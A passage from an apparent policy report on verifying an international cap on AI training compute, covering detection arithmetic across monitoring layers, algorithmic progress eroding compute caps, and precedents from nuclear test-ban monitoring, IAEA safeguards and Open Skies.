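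The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. This comes to roughly 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the example run's compute. At the example's speed per chip, repeating the whole run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or nearly $9 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Re-running 1% of the steps would cost less than $90,000, which a university could afford. Different groups could check different segments and publish their results.

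To repeat the run exactly, outsiders also need the details that *OVIG* lists, closely spaced checkpoints and the optimiser's state. Without these, they can still train a similar model on the published data and see whether it performs about as well. If it does, the developer's account is more plausible, but the developer could still have used some undeclared data.

Liu and Sharma distinguish full openness from publishing only the parameters. If the data are also public, their system can check whether the developer used a particular text. With only the parameters, it can still detect the use of undeclared text, such as the answers to a test, but it can't confirm that the model learned from everything the developer listed.

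Even a perfect match would cover only the published run, and the same team could have trained a second model in secret.

Publishing everything about a training run also releases the model itself. Shavit notes that people can copy a model's parameters undetected and run the model on consumer hardware, and that further training can make an existing model harmful. Full publication may suit a public research model like Apertus, but a treaty meant to contain dangerous models could hardly require developers to publish them.

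## How much is gained by combining independent methods?

Every method described so far can miss a violation. Satellites may overlook a buried cluster, and a re-run covers only the work the prover declared. Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten methods, found none foolproof and suggested combining them so that each can catch violations the others miss. How much this helps depends on whether the methods tend to miss the same violations.

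### Six layers and the weakest check

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that together cover four checks: whether declared work is genuine, whether it follows the rules, whether known clusters do undeclared work, and whether hidden clusters exist. A complete layer could verify a treaty on its own, and each further layer backs up all four checks. They count six layers and call them "largely independent".

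| Layer | Work in known clusters (first three checks) | Hidden clusters (fourth check) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Chips that run only permitted work |
| Network taps | Verifiers compare traffic with declared work and test models on trusted computers | Inspectors follow chips from factory to scrapyard |
| Power and other physical sensors | Verifiers estimate total computation, re-run samples and test models on trusted computers | Sealed servers that run only permitted work |
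| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The same |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare the accounts of different staff | The same |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit informants and intercept communications | The same |

If a regime would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 40% of hidden clusters, a cheat will build a hidden cluster and face a 40% chance of being caught. An extra independent method with a 50% chance of success would raise that chance to 70% if it were used to search for hidden clusters. Adding it to one of the stronger checks would raise that check from 95% to 97.5%, but the cheat would still build a hidden cluster.

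Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this search is also the first check to fail as violations require less computation, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to search. Yet the eight proposals they compared concentrate on what happens inside monitored sites.

### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose three methods each catch half of all violations:

- If they are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%.
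- If one shared cause blinds all three 30% of the time, they catch 0.7 × 87.5% ≈ 61%.
- With six such methods and the same shared cause, the figure is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5^6) ≈ 69%.

The total can't pass 70% while the shared cause remains, however many methods the verifier adds. Removing that cause from the original three methods would help more than adding three new ones.

Evidence added up slowly in the power-meter tests by Kimpson and colleagues. On average, their program had a 27% chance of detecting the best-disguised runs in any five-minute period. If the periods were independent, it would have caught 98% of those runs within an hour, or 12 periods. It caught 44% in an hour and 75% in six hours. Each simulated run kept the same rhythm and background all day, so a disguise that worked once tended to keep working. Some of the gap may also come from the stricter alarm threshold that repeated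 testing requires.

Combining methods also multiplies false alarms. If each of the three methods wrongly flags 1% of honest sites, the verifier's rule for acting makes an enormous difference:

| The verifier acts on | Violations caught | False alarms at 1,000 honest sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one alarm | 87.5% | About 30 |
| Two alarms out of three | 50% | About 0.3 |
| All three alarms | 12.5% | About 0.001 |

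If exactly one of the thousand sites were guilty, a site with at least one alarm would have only about a 3% chance of being guilty. With two alarms, the chance would be about 63%. But the two-alarm rule catches no more violations than a single method. It also depends on the false alarms being independent. If an unfamiliar but legal type of model set off two methods together at 0.5% of sites, the verifier would have five false alarms.

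A verifier can make this choice less stark by responding in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks at that site, a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. Suppose a single alarm leads only to an investigation, which confirms 90% of real violations and clears 95% of honest sites. The verifier would then catch 79% of violations and wrongly accuse one or two sites. This assumes that the investigators have a separate source of evidence. If they rely on the same faulty declaration that caused the sensor errors, they will add little.

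The alarm also has to come before training ends. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that nobody can easily prove that every copy is gone. This deadline matters most for the slower methods. In the earlier illustration, 200 insiders had a 63% chance of producing a leak within a year, but the chance within a 90-day training run is about 22%.

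### What could blind several layers at once?

The on-chip layer depends on the companies that design and make the chips. One flaw, accidental or deliberate, could undermine both the signed records and the locks against forbidden work. The off-chip layers avoid much of this problem, but a verifier may want to re-run declared work on the same type of chip the prover uses, and Baker and colleagues warn that a hidden backdoor could compromise those tests too. Replacing flawed chips would be slow and expensive. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

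False declarations could mislead several layers too. The taps, sensors and re-runs all compare evidence with what the prover declared, and undeclared clusters have no taps or meters. Baker and colleagues concede that chips locked to permitted work are only a partly independent safeguard against hidden clusters, because someone must first find the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters, by other means. The starting list has large gaps. Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, about 1.1 million of these were in the Chinese total, and the other 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

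Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much intelligence work depend on the same few hundred people. A state that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely weakens all three methods. Intelligence agencies can also intercept messages and break into computers, so intelligence work is the most independent of the three.

Links between layers can also make cheating harder. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip design normally requires several sign-offs and that many people in the company would know about it. A state that sabotaged the on-chip layer by changing a design would therefore create potential whistleblowers.

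Hiding a cluster involves similar trade-offs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could technically train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Thermal sensors probably wouldn't find a working site except in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones look more promising, especially if the parties agree to host them. A state could maintain a cluster much more easily in a mine and disguise the construction as ordinary mining, but the finished site might be easier to detect.

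The technical layers inside a known data centre seem "largely independent", since a trick that defeats a power meter won't necessarily defeat a network tap. That description is too generous for hidden clusters, where the six layers draw on roughly three sources of evidence: records of chips, the people involved and national intelligence. If each source had a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87.5% with three sources, compared with 98.4% with six. Both figures ignore any remaining shared cause of failure.

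### What if danger no longer needs much computation?

Satellites, chip records and compute accounting all depend on the assumption that a dangerous model takes a lot of computation to train. If that stopped being true, all three methods would become less useful at once, however well each one worked.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Applied to the example run of 10^26 FLOP, these rates would shrink the cluster needed to match its result in 90 days:

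| Rate of algorithmic progress | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times a year | 32,000 chips | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 60 times a year | 32,000 chips | 530 | 9 |

Even at the slower rate, the cluster would fall below 5,000 chips within two years. Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor sites of that size. At the faster rate, the cluster would be little more than one server.

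Recent data suggest that progress may be speeding up. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, here OpenAI's own code, after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

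Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

This doesn't mean a FLOP cap now becomes outdated seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation, which a cap would prevent. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with spare computing capacity to use. If so, the recent pace may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's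 shape is an artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which considers this possible but doubtful.

Under gw's explanation, a treaty cap that looked safe could still be out of date within months if a single model can incorporate two years of research at once. OpenAI thinks a sudden wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, which would take better algorithms into account automatically. A verifier could measure the loss of a declared model on trusted computers. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, so different companies' models can be compared when the companies use the same data and split text into tokens the same way. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,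 notes that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A limit on loss also wouldn't help find undeclared models, so the verifier would still have to look for the chips.

The main reply to these objections is that compute limits delay dangerous models, which gives states time to prepare defences. Suppose the smallest dangerous model today needs ten times the permitted FLOP. Better algorithms would bring it under the cap in about 25 months at the slower of Barnett's rates, and in about seven months at the faster one. Baker and colleagues add that states could gain more time, at considerable cost, by restricting chip production and perhaps the experiments that use the most computation.

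A cap on computation might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many algorithmic improvements increase efficiency mainly in very large training runs. Frontier developers gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while developers of small models gained far less. A cap could therefore make new algorithms both less useful and harder to discover.

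Other researchers expect a smaller effect. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated how many past innovations would have been possible under various compute caps and concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have favoured algorithms for large runs because they expected more computation each year. Under a lasting cap, they might learn to make better use of small runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also thinks the slowdown from fixed computation would probably be small. He bases this on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would test it.

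Barnett concludes that states would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Verifiers might then have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. This would make verification rely more on the staff-based layers, which would be much less effective if AI systems did the research.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

No calculation can show whether 87.5% detection is enough or 30 false alarms are too many. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An article in War on the Rocks recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would provide reassurance, but also create opportunities for spying.

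Neither number came from a technical expert, and expertise couldn't have settled the matter. As an invented example, suppose there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 35% chance. (Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors.) A scientist could work out both percentages, but each government had to decide how much a missed test would matter to it and how much spying it would tolerate.

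An AI treaty would involve the same kind of judgement. A government that feared a rival's secret project might be willing to investigate 30 innocent sites to avoid missing one that broke the treaty, while the government hosting those sites might see 30 attempts at industrial espionage. Better technology won't necessarily settle this disagreement. The War on the Rocks article argues that more powerful analysis can expose more secrets as well as more violations. If the parties restrict the analysis to protect those secrets, domestic opponents can use the remaining doubt to demand more assurance.

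In 1963, the negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty that the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspections. Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by limiting the size of data centres, which satellites can check fairly well, and leaving training runs out of the treaty.

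## How have earlier treaties kept restricted data alongside open data?

In 1996, the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bans the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out. Its monitoring system has collected restricted data for more than two decades. Over the same period, earthquake scientists have published data from similar instruments, and sometimes from the same ones.

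The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty isn't in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A preparatory body in Vienna, known by the future organisation's name, CTBTO, already runs the monitoring system. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

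### Four kinds of sensor

The finished network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of the total of 337 in February, and the last of the American stations, in Antarctica, gained its certificate in October. The stations use four technologies:

- **Seismic** stations record vibrations in the ground. Fifty primary stations send data all the time, and 120 auxiliary ones send it on request.
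- **Hydroacoustic** stations listen for explosions in the oceans. Six have underwater microphones at a depth where sound can cross an ocean with little loss, and five pick up the same waves when they hit a coast.
- **Infrasound** stations detect sound too low for people to hear.
- **Radionuclide** stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also for radioactive gases. The 16 laboratories analyse samples from these stations.

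Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound monitoring can locate an explosion but can't reliably show that it was nuclear. Radionuclides can show this, but the wind may take days or weeks to carry them to a station.

The results go to a data centre in Vienna. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, computers there send out lists of events after one, four and six hours, and analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Every state that has signed the treaty has a right to the raw data as well as the analysis. The treaty leaves it to the states, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

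About 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Another 34 signatories had no access, and some states with access made little use of it. CTBTO's total budget that year was $139 million.

### Who may use the data?

The treaty requires states to treat as confidential the data they receive in confidence from the organisation. But the state that hosts a station owns its data, and can publish it. As a result, different groups have quite different access:

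| User | What they can get | How fast | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signatory states | All raw data and bulletins | Near real time | Secure account, confidentiality |
| Tsunami warning centres | Data useful for tsunami warnings | Near real time | Agreement with CTBTO |
| Scientists | Data needed for one approved project | Archive data only | Signed contract |
| Everyone else | Stations whose host publishes the data | Often near real time | Usually none |

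The scientists' contract is strict. According to *vDec*, CTBTO's description of the scheme, an organisation can name at most three people to request data, has to give their nationalities, and can't pass the data on or publish it in raw form. Under CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), researchers also send any publication to the secretariat in advance and can go ahead if the secretariat raises no objection within five working days. Under the rules, scientists can study the recordings but don't receive the bulletins that apply event screening, which helps to separate natural events from possible explosions.

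The exception for tsunamis followed the Indian Ocean earthquake of 26 December 2004, which registered at 78 treaty stations. Indonesia and Thailand were among the affected countries that received the data. India could not receive it because it had refused to sign the treaty. In March 2005, the member states agreed to a trial in which the secretariat sent live data to warning organisations that UNESCO recognised.

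Member states had argued for years about wider access to test-ban monitoring data, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*. Some thought the treaty allowed data to go only to signatory governments, while the United States and others pointed out that nothing in it explicitly banned other recipients. Some members worried that the test-ban organisation would turn into a disaster-warning service. Brazil and Argentina objected that if the United States could get round-the-clock data without ratifying the treaty, it would have less reason to ratify.

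The trial became permanent. By October 2025, the CTBTO had agreements covering tsunami centres in 21 countries, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

Host states have made the system more open by publishing their own data. Since 2014, Australia, Britain and the United States have made the data from all their hydroacoustic stations freely available. These include four of the six underwater stations and one of the five coastal stations, according to *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022). Geoscience Australia, the national geological agency, publishes all the Australian seismic data it collects.

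Restricting a station's data doesn't always keep the information private. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* identifies two coastal stations whose data is restricted, but which are so close to seismometers with open data that the recordings are probably almost identical.

### The open networks

Before the treaty existed, IRIS, a consortium of American research institutions, had built seismic stations around the world for earthquake research and shared the recordings openly. When the treaty opened for signature, more than 50 of these stations also joined the treaty's network, according to *Global Neighborhood Watch* (1996), a press release from NSF, the US science agency that paid for many of them. The same instrument could then supply both a restricted system and a public archive.

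In some regions, the open networks were also more sensitive than the treaty required. The treaty's seismic network had to detect events of magnitude 4.25, which corresponds to an explosion of about one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). NSF reported that regional stations in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan could detect events about one magnitude smaller, equivalent to explosions about 20 times less powerful, over some 10 million square kilometres. Earthquake networks in the United States could detect explosions more than 200 times smaller than the treaty required.

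These comparisons used the minimum requirement, which the finished treaty network exceeds. But a state planning a secret test in 1996 already had to consider thousands of instruments that no treaty body controlled.

### North Korea's test of September 2017

North Korea carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, inside a mountain at Punggye-ri.

The treaty network recorded North Korea's September 2017 nuclear test at 189 stations and measured a magnitude of 6.07. The data centre located the test to within 109 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle about 12 kilometres across. For the first North Korean test, in 2006, 22 stations contributed and the area was 880 square kilometres. The 2017 location was more precise partly because the explosion was larger and partly because the network had more stations. States received the recordings in near real time.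 On the data centre's normal schedule, the first automatic list was due at about 04:30 and the analysts' bulletin by 5 September. CTBTO reports that the bulletin arrived on time.

**Open stations** recorded the test within minutes. The first wave took 7 minutes and 25 seconds to reach a public seismometer on Wake Island in the Pacific, about 4,300 kilometres away. Six underwater microphones nearby also recorded it. They belong to the treaty network, but the United States publishes their data. *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* includes 13 lines of computer code that download and plot these recordings. The paper uses tiny differences in arrival time between the microphones to calculate that the wave came from the direction of North Korea. The wave crossed the microphones about ten times faster than sound travels in water, so it must have come through the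 rock. The paper was published five years after the test, but anyone could have done this analysis on the day. The US Geological Survey, which also publishes its results, put the magnitude at 6.3.

**Satellite analysts** took longer but could see the damage. On 5 September, the website 38 North published commercial images from the day after the test, which showed landslides across the mountain. A 2018 study in *Science* used radar images to measure horizontal ground shifts of up to 3.5 metres.

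This test was easy to confirm even without the open data, because the explosion was huge and North Korea announced it. But the open data let a scientist in a country that distrusted both the treaty organization in Vienna and the US government download the recordings and check them independently. Satellite data helped explain what the explosion had done to the mountain.

### The disputed event at Lop Nur

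A much smaller event shows how combining restricted and open data works when the facts are in dispute. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, the site of its earlier tests. China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, later gave the time as 09:18 UTC and the magnitude as 2.75, and said the event was almost certainly an explosion.

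The CTBTO answered on 17 February that its network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level, so the data alone couldn't show what had caused them.

Two days later, NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that runs Norway's national data centre for the treaty, published its own analysis. The mix of waves was consistent with an explosion, but small earthquakes can produce a similar pattern, and only one station had a good recording. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that a nuclear test of this magnitude would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons of TNT (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear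 test*). If China had set it off in a large underground cavity to muffle the vibrations, the yield could have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study of public sources by the Washington think tank CSIS, also found nothing conclusive in the images. It found no event at the site in public earthquake databases, where the nearest candidate was an earthquake about 200 kilometres away. Those databases had therefore missed a signal that the treaty network had recorded.

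Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the treaty network's recordings again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of known past events. The official bulletin listed one event in the region over three days. Kitov's program found 30, including 20 between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, which suggests mining and other industrial work. Human analysts hadn't yet reviewed these events, and the search didn't settle the allegation. But it showed how much information can remain in restricted data after the official analysis, which is a good argument for letting outside researchers use the data.

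In *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (Science, 2026), Columbia University geophysicist Paul Richards says that China's own earthquake network, which is largely closed to outsiders, surely has better recordings of the alleged blast. China could release them if it wanted to clear its name. The United States might also have more evidence, but Yeaw declined to say whether it did.

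Even so, under the restricted system, the public had more to go on than two governments' claims. NORSAR, which had no obvious reason to favour either side, could examine the signal and publish its conclusion. In a dispute, an independent organisation that can see the data and publish its judgement is probably more useful than another earthquake database.

### Did openness harm the treaty system?

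There is little sign that sharing data for tsunami warnings weakened the nuclear test-ban treaty. The monitoring network kept growing after the decision to share, and states still host stations and send their data to Vienna. The United States has continued to receive data without ratifying the treaty, as Brazil and Argentina feared. But its Senate had already voted against ratification in 1999, so data-sharing can hardly be the main reason it hasn't ratified. Nobody can say what would have happened if the data had not been shared.

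Openness probably also did little harm because each state decided for itself what to release. China didn't have to publish its recordings when Australia did. But coverage is worst where a state has chosen secrecy, which may be where the rest of the world most wants to look.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA works under much tighter rules. It checks that states use their nuclear material for civilian purposes, and this requires access to the inside of their plants. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information:

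| Stream | Example | Main weakness | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What states declare | A list of all nuclear material at a plant, with its type, quantity and location | The state may leave something out | The IAEA, in confidence |
| What the IAEA collects | Inspectors' measurements, cameras and seals | Routine work centres on declared sites | The IAEA, in confidence |
| Other information | News, scientific papers, images, and tips from other states | Errors, gaps and possible forgeries | Much of it is public, but the IAEA's collection is not |

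Restricted and open data are useful together mainly because analysts can compare them. Suppose a state declares 10 tonnes of uranium at a plant and inspectors find 10 tonnes there. If a trade journal has reported a delivery of 12 tonnes, analysts have a reason to ask about the other two that they would not have had from the declaration and inspection alone.

For the third stream, the IAEA has an internal database called the Open Source Information System. Twice a day, software searches the web for terms related to nuclear technology and collects news reports, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts. It labels each item by country, facility and stage of nuclear production, and an AI system predicts how relevant the item is. Analysts then confirm or discard the items by hand, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. They use the remaining items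 when they review each state's nuclear programme, roughly once a year.

The IAEA uses open information but keeps what it learns under safeguards agreements confidential. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) notes that these agreements forbid the agency from publishing that information or passing it to any state, organisation or person. Inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who takes it to the agency's board of governors. The member states on the board then decide on a response without having all the evidence. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, every state receives the raw data and draws its own conclusions.

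The difference makes sense given what the data contains. A seismic recording gives the time, place and rough size of an explosion. An inspector inside an enrichment plant may see commercial secrets and technology that could help another country build a bomb.

### When the evidence comes from somebody else

Tips from other states have caused the IAEA more trouble than newspaper articles have. From 2005, the agency examined documents, largely from foreign intelligence services, that seemed to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries and complained that it couldn't inspect them. The IAEA told its board in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and that it wasn't authorised to give Iran copies.

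The agency continued to investigate, also using other sources, and concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. The outside information had been a valuable lead, but its suppliers wanted to protect their sources, so for years Iran could plausibly object that it was not allowed to examine the evidence against it. An accuser can share a commercial satellite image without exposing a secret source.

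During the test-ban treaty negotiations, some states wanted to exclude national intelligence from requests for on-site inspections, or at least to treat requests based on it differently from those based on the shared monitoring network. Chalmers and Wingo report that the treaty lets states use national intelligence. A state with secret evidence would still have to persuade other members of the 51-member council, since an inspection needs 30 votes. Some members might not understand the evidence or trust its source.

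### Open Skies: images for members only

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, produces images that are shared more widely than secret intelligence but are less open than public data. Its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. Any member can obtain a copy of the pictures, so a small country without satellites can use the same images as a large one. Officials from the observed country are on board and watch the crew take the pictures, so that country can't easily call them fakes.

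The Open Skies Treaty limits ordinary photographs to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which was far better than anything on public sale when states signed it in 1992. Commercial satellites now offer similar detail to any customer, so the treaty's images are less distinctive, but its procedure for agreeing that they are genuine still is. Despite the shared images, the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after years of accusing each other of restricting flights.

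### What 33 treaties have in common

These cases are a small selection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts inspectors into three types: those the parties send to inspect each other, those who work for a new organisation the treaty creates, and those an existing organisation supplies.

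Treaties with many members used inspectors from an organisation 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two states. In two-state treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

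Andersson Sundén and colleagues see this as strong historical support for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors. The pattern is clear, but even among large treaties, slightly less than half (47.4%) had their own inspectors. Neutral inspectors would have almost no precedent in an agreement between only the United States and China.

The database also shows that regimes with institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as regimes whose parties inspected each other. Such monitoring includes the IAEA's cameras and seals and the test-ban network. One reason may be that a permanent organisation can pay for equipment and run it for decades. The choice of inspector therefore matters a good deal for who sees the data, because a regime with a secretariat will probably produce a continuous stream of data, and its members will have to agree on who else can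 use it.

These figures describe how states designed their treaties, not which designs worked best. With only 33 treaties, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the percentages.

### Where does the comparison with AI fail?

The test-ban system can be so open largely because vibrations from an explosion cross borders, and anyone with a seismometer on a Pacific island can record a test in North Korea. Independent scientists could therefore set up an open seismic network without asking North Korea. A training run sends out nothing comparable, since the signals that distinguish it from other work are mostly inside the building. Scientists would need permission to put power meters in a Chinese or American data centre.

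Another difference is that the test-ban treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small, and requires no routine declarations, while a cap on training runs would forbid only the largest AI projects. A verifier of the cap would therefore need to know how much computation each site had done and for what. The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material are a closer model in that respect. But inspectors can weigh uranium and nobody can copy it, whereas a thief can copy a finished AI model and leave the original in place.

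Andersson Sundén and colleagues point to three other differences:

- **Civilian use.** The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This matters less for a simple cap on FLOP, which inspectors could check without judging the model. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses, and the IAEA has dealt with that for decades by counting material.
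- **Pay.** International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have to compete with the companies it inspects for the same people.
- **Speed.** The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work. AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the rules for inspecting them would need constant revision.

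Treaty members can also be slow to decide who may see the data. The test-ban members agreed in 2002 to release old earthquake recordings to a research centre, but they began sharing current ones with outsiders only after a tsunami killed hundreds of thousands of people. A seismic station produces much the same kind of data for decades, so a decision about who can see it stays valid. With AI, a reading that reveals nothing important about today's models might expose a trade secret in next year's, so the parties would have to reconsider what they could safely publish.

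## Can treaty-controlled and open data on AI training coexist?

Treaty-controlled and open data would have to coexist to some extent, because Epoch AI already publishes capacity estimates for 96 data centres. Any secretariat would therefore work alongside outsiders who have their own data. The parties could decide how much more data to make public, and how hard to make it for outsiders to learn secrets by combining public and restricted data.

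| | Restricted data only | Open data only | Tiered mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could detect a violation? | The parties and the secretariat | Anyone, but mainly violations visible from outside | Anyone for large sites, the secretariat for the work inside them |
| Who would believe the finding? | States that trust the secretariat | People who can repeat the analysis, though the accused can deny it | Both groups, if the public evidence and the secretariat agree |
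| What would leak? | Whatever hackers, spies or insiders take | Whatever developers publish, and what others infer from it | Little from each release, possibly much more from several together |

To see how the options differ in practice, suppose the operator of the example cluster has told the secretariat in confidence that its 32,000 chips are serving users. The local utility measures the site's power twice a second. A university group runs the program by Kimpson and colleagues on those readings and finds the one-second rhythm of training.

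This assumes unusually good public data. Hourly readings would show only a steady 45 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this could also come from a smelter or a paper mill.

The fast readings would leave some doubt too. If the group tested 1,000 sites and one was cheating, the program, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about ten honest sites, and somebody would have to investigate further.

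### If only the parties see the data

If all the data were restricted, the utility would send its readings only to the secretariat. Even if it also published them, the university group wouldn't know that anything was wrong, because training below the cap is legal and only the secretariat knows that the operator declared something else.

The secretariat could notice the contradiction within a day, ask for the data behind some of the hashes from the network taps, and re-run a sample. If the operator had trained a small permitted model and filed the wrong declaration, the re-run would support that explanation. No other option gives investigators a better chance of finding out what happened.

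People with access to treaty-controlled data may have trouble convincing those without it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. That seems right when the alternative is an accusation by a rival. But a government outside the treaty would still receive the secretariat's findings without the evidence behind them.

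The public might not even get a verdict. Under a treaty between the United States and China, both governments might prefer to settle a violation quietly, especially if each had something to hide. Larger treaties have a related problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

Restricting data also gives secrets only limited protection. In a US–China treaty, each side most fears disclosure to the other. Confidentiality would keep American data from journalists and small states, but not from China, unless the secretariat or a sealed computer also kept the data from the parties.

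### If everyone sees the data

With open data only, the university group would publish its alarm and other scientists could repeat the analysis the same day. The operator might reply that it was serving users in an unusual way. Outsiders could not check this without the records of the work. An innocent operator could clear its name by publishing those records, but it would have good commercial reasons to refuse. A guilty operator would refuse as well, so outsiders would learn very little from a refusal.

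Open evidence can still stand up to official denials. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. Journalists used satellite images and videos to show that the United States had probably fired it, which the Pentagon initially disputed, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). In an update on 6 April, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) said numerous news organisations had reported that a US military investigation reached the same conclusion. (Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told Congress that the investigation was still going on.)

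A government can also reject this kind of evidence altogether. *US Satellite Firm Blacks Out Iran War Images Per US Government Request* quotes the defense secretary as saying, "Open source is not the place to determine what did or did not happen." The journalists at least had a damaged building to examine, while a forbidden training run would leave no such damage.

Open data also depends on the companies that sell it. Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began holding back new images of the Gulf region on 6 March 2026. Columbia Journalism Review describes how the delay grew:

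- On 6 March, Planet introduced a delay of four days.
- On 11 March, it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran.
- On 4 April, it withheld the images indefinitely at the request of the US government, with exceptions case by case.

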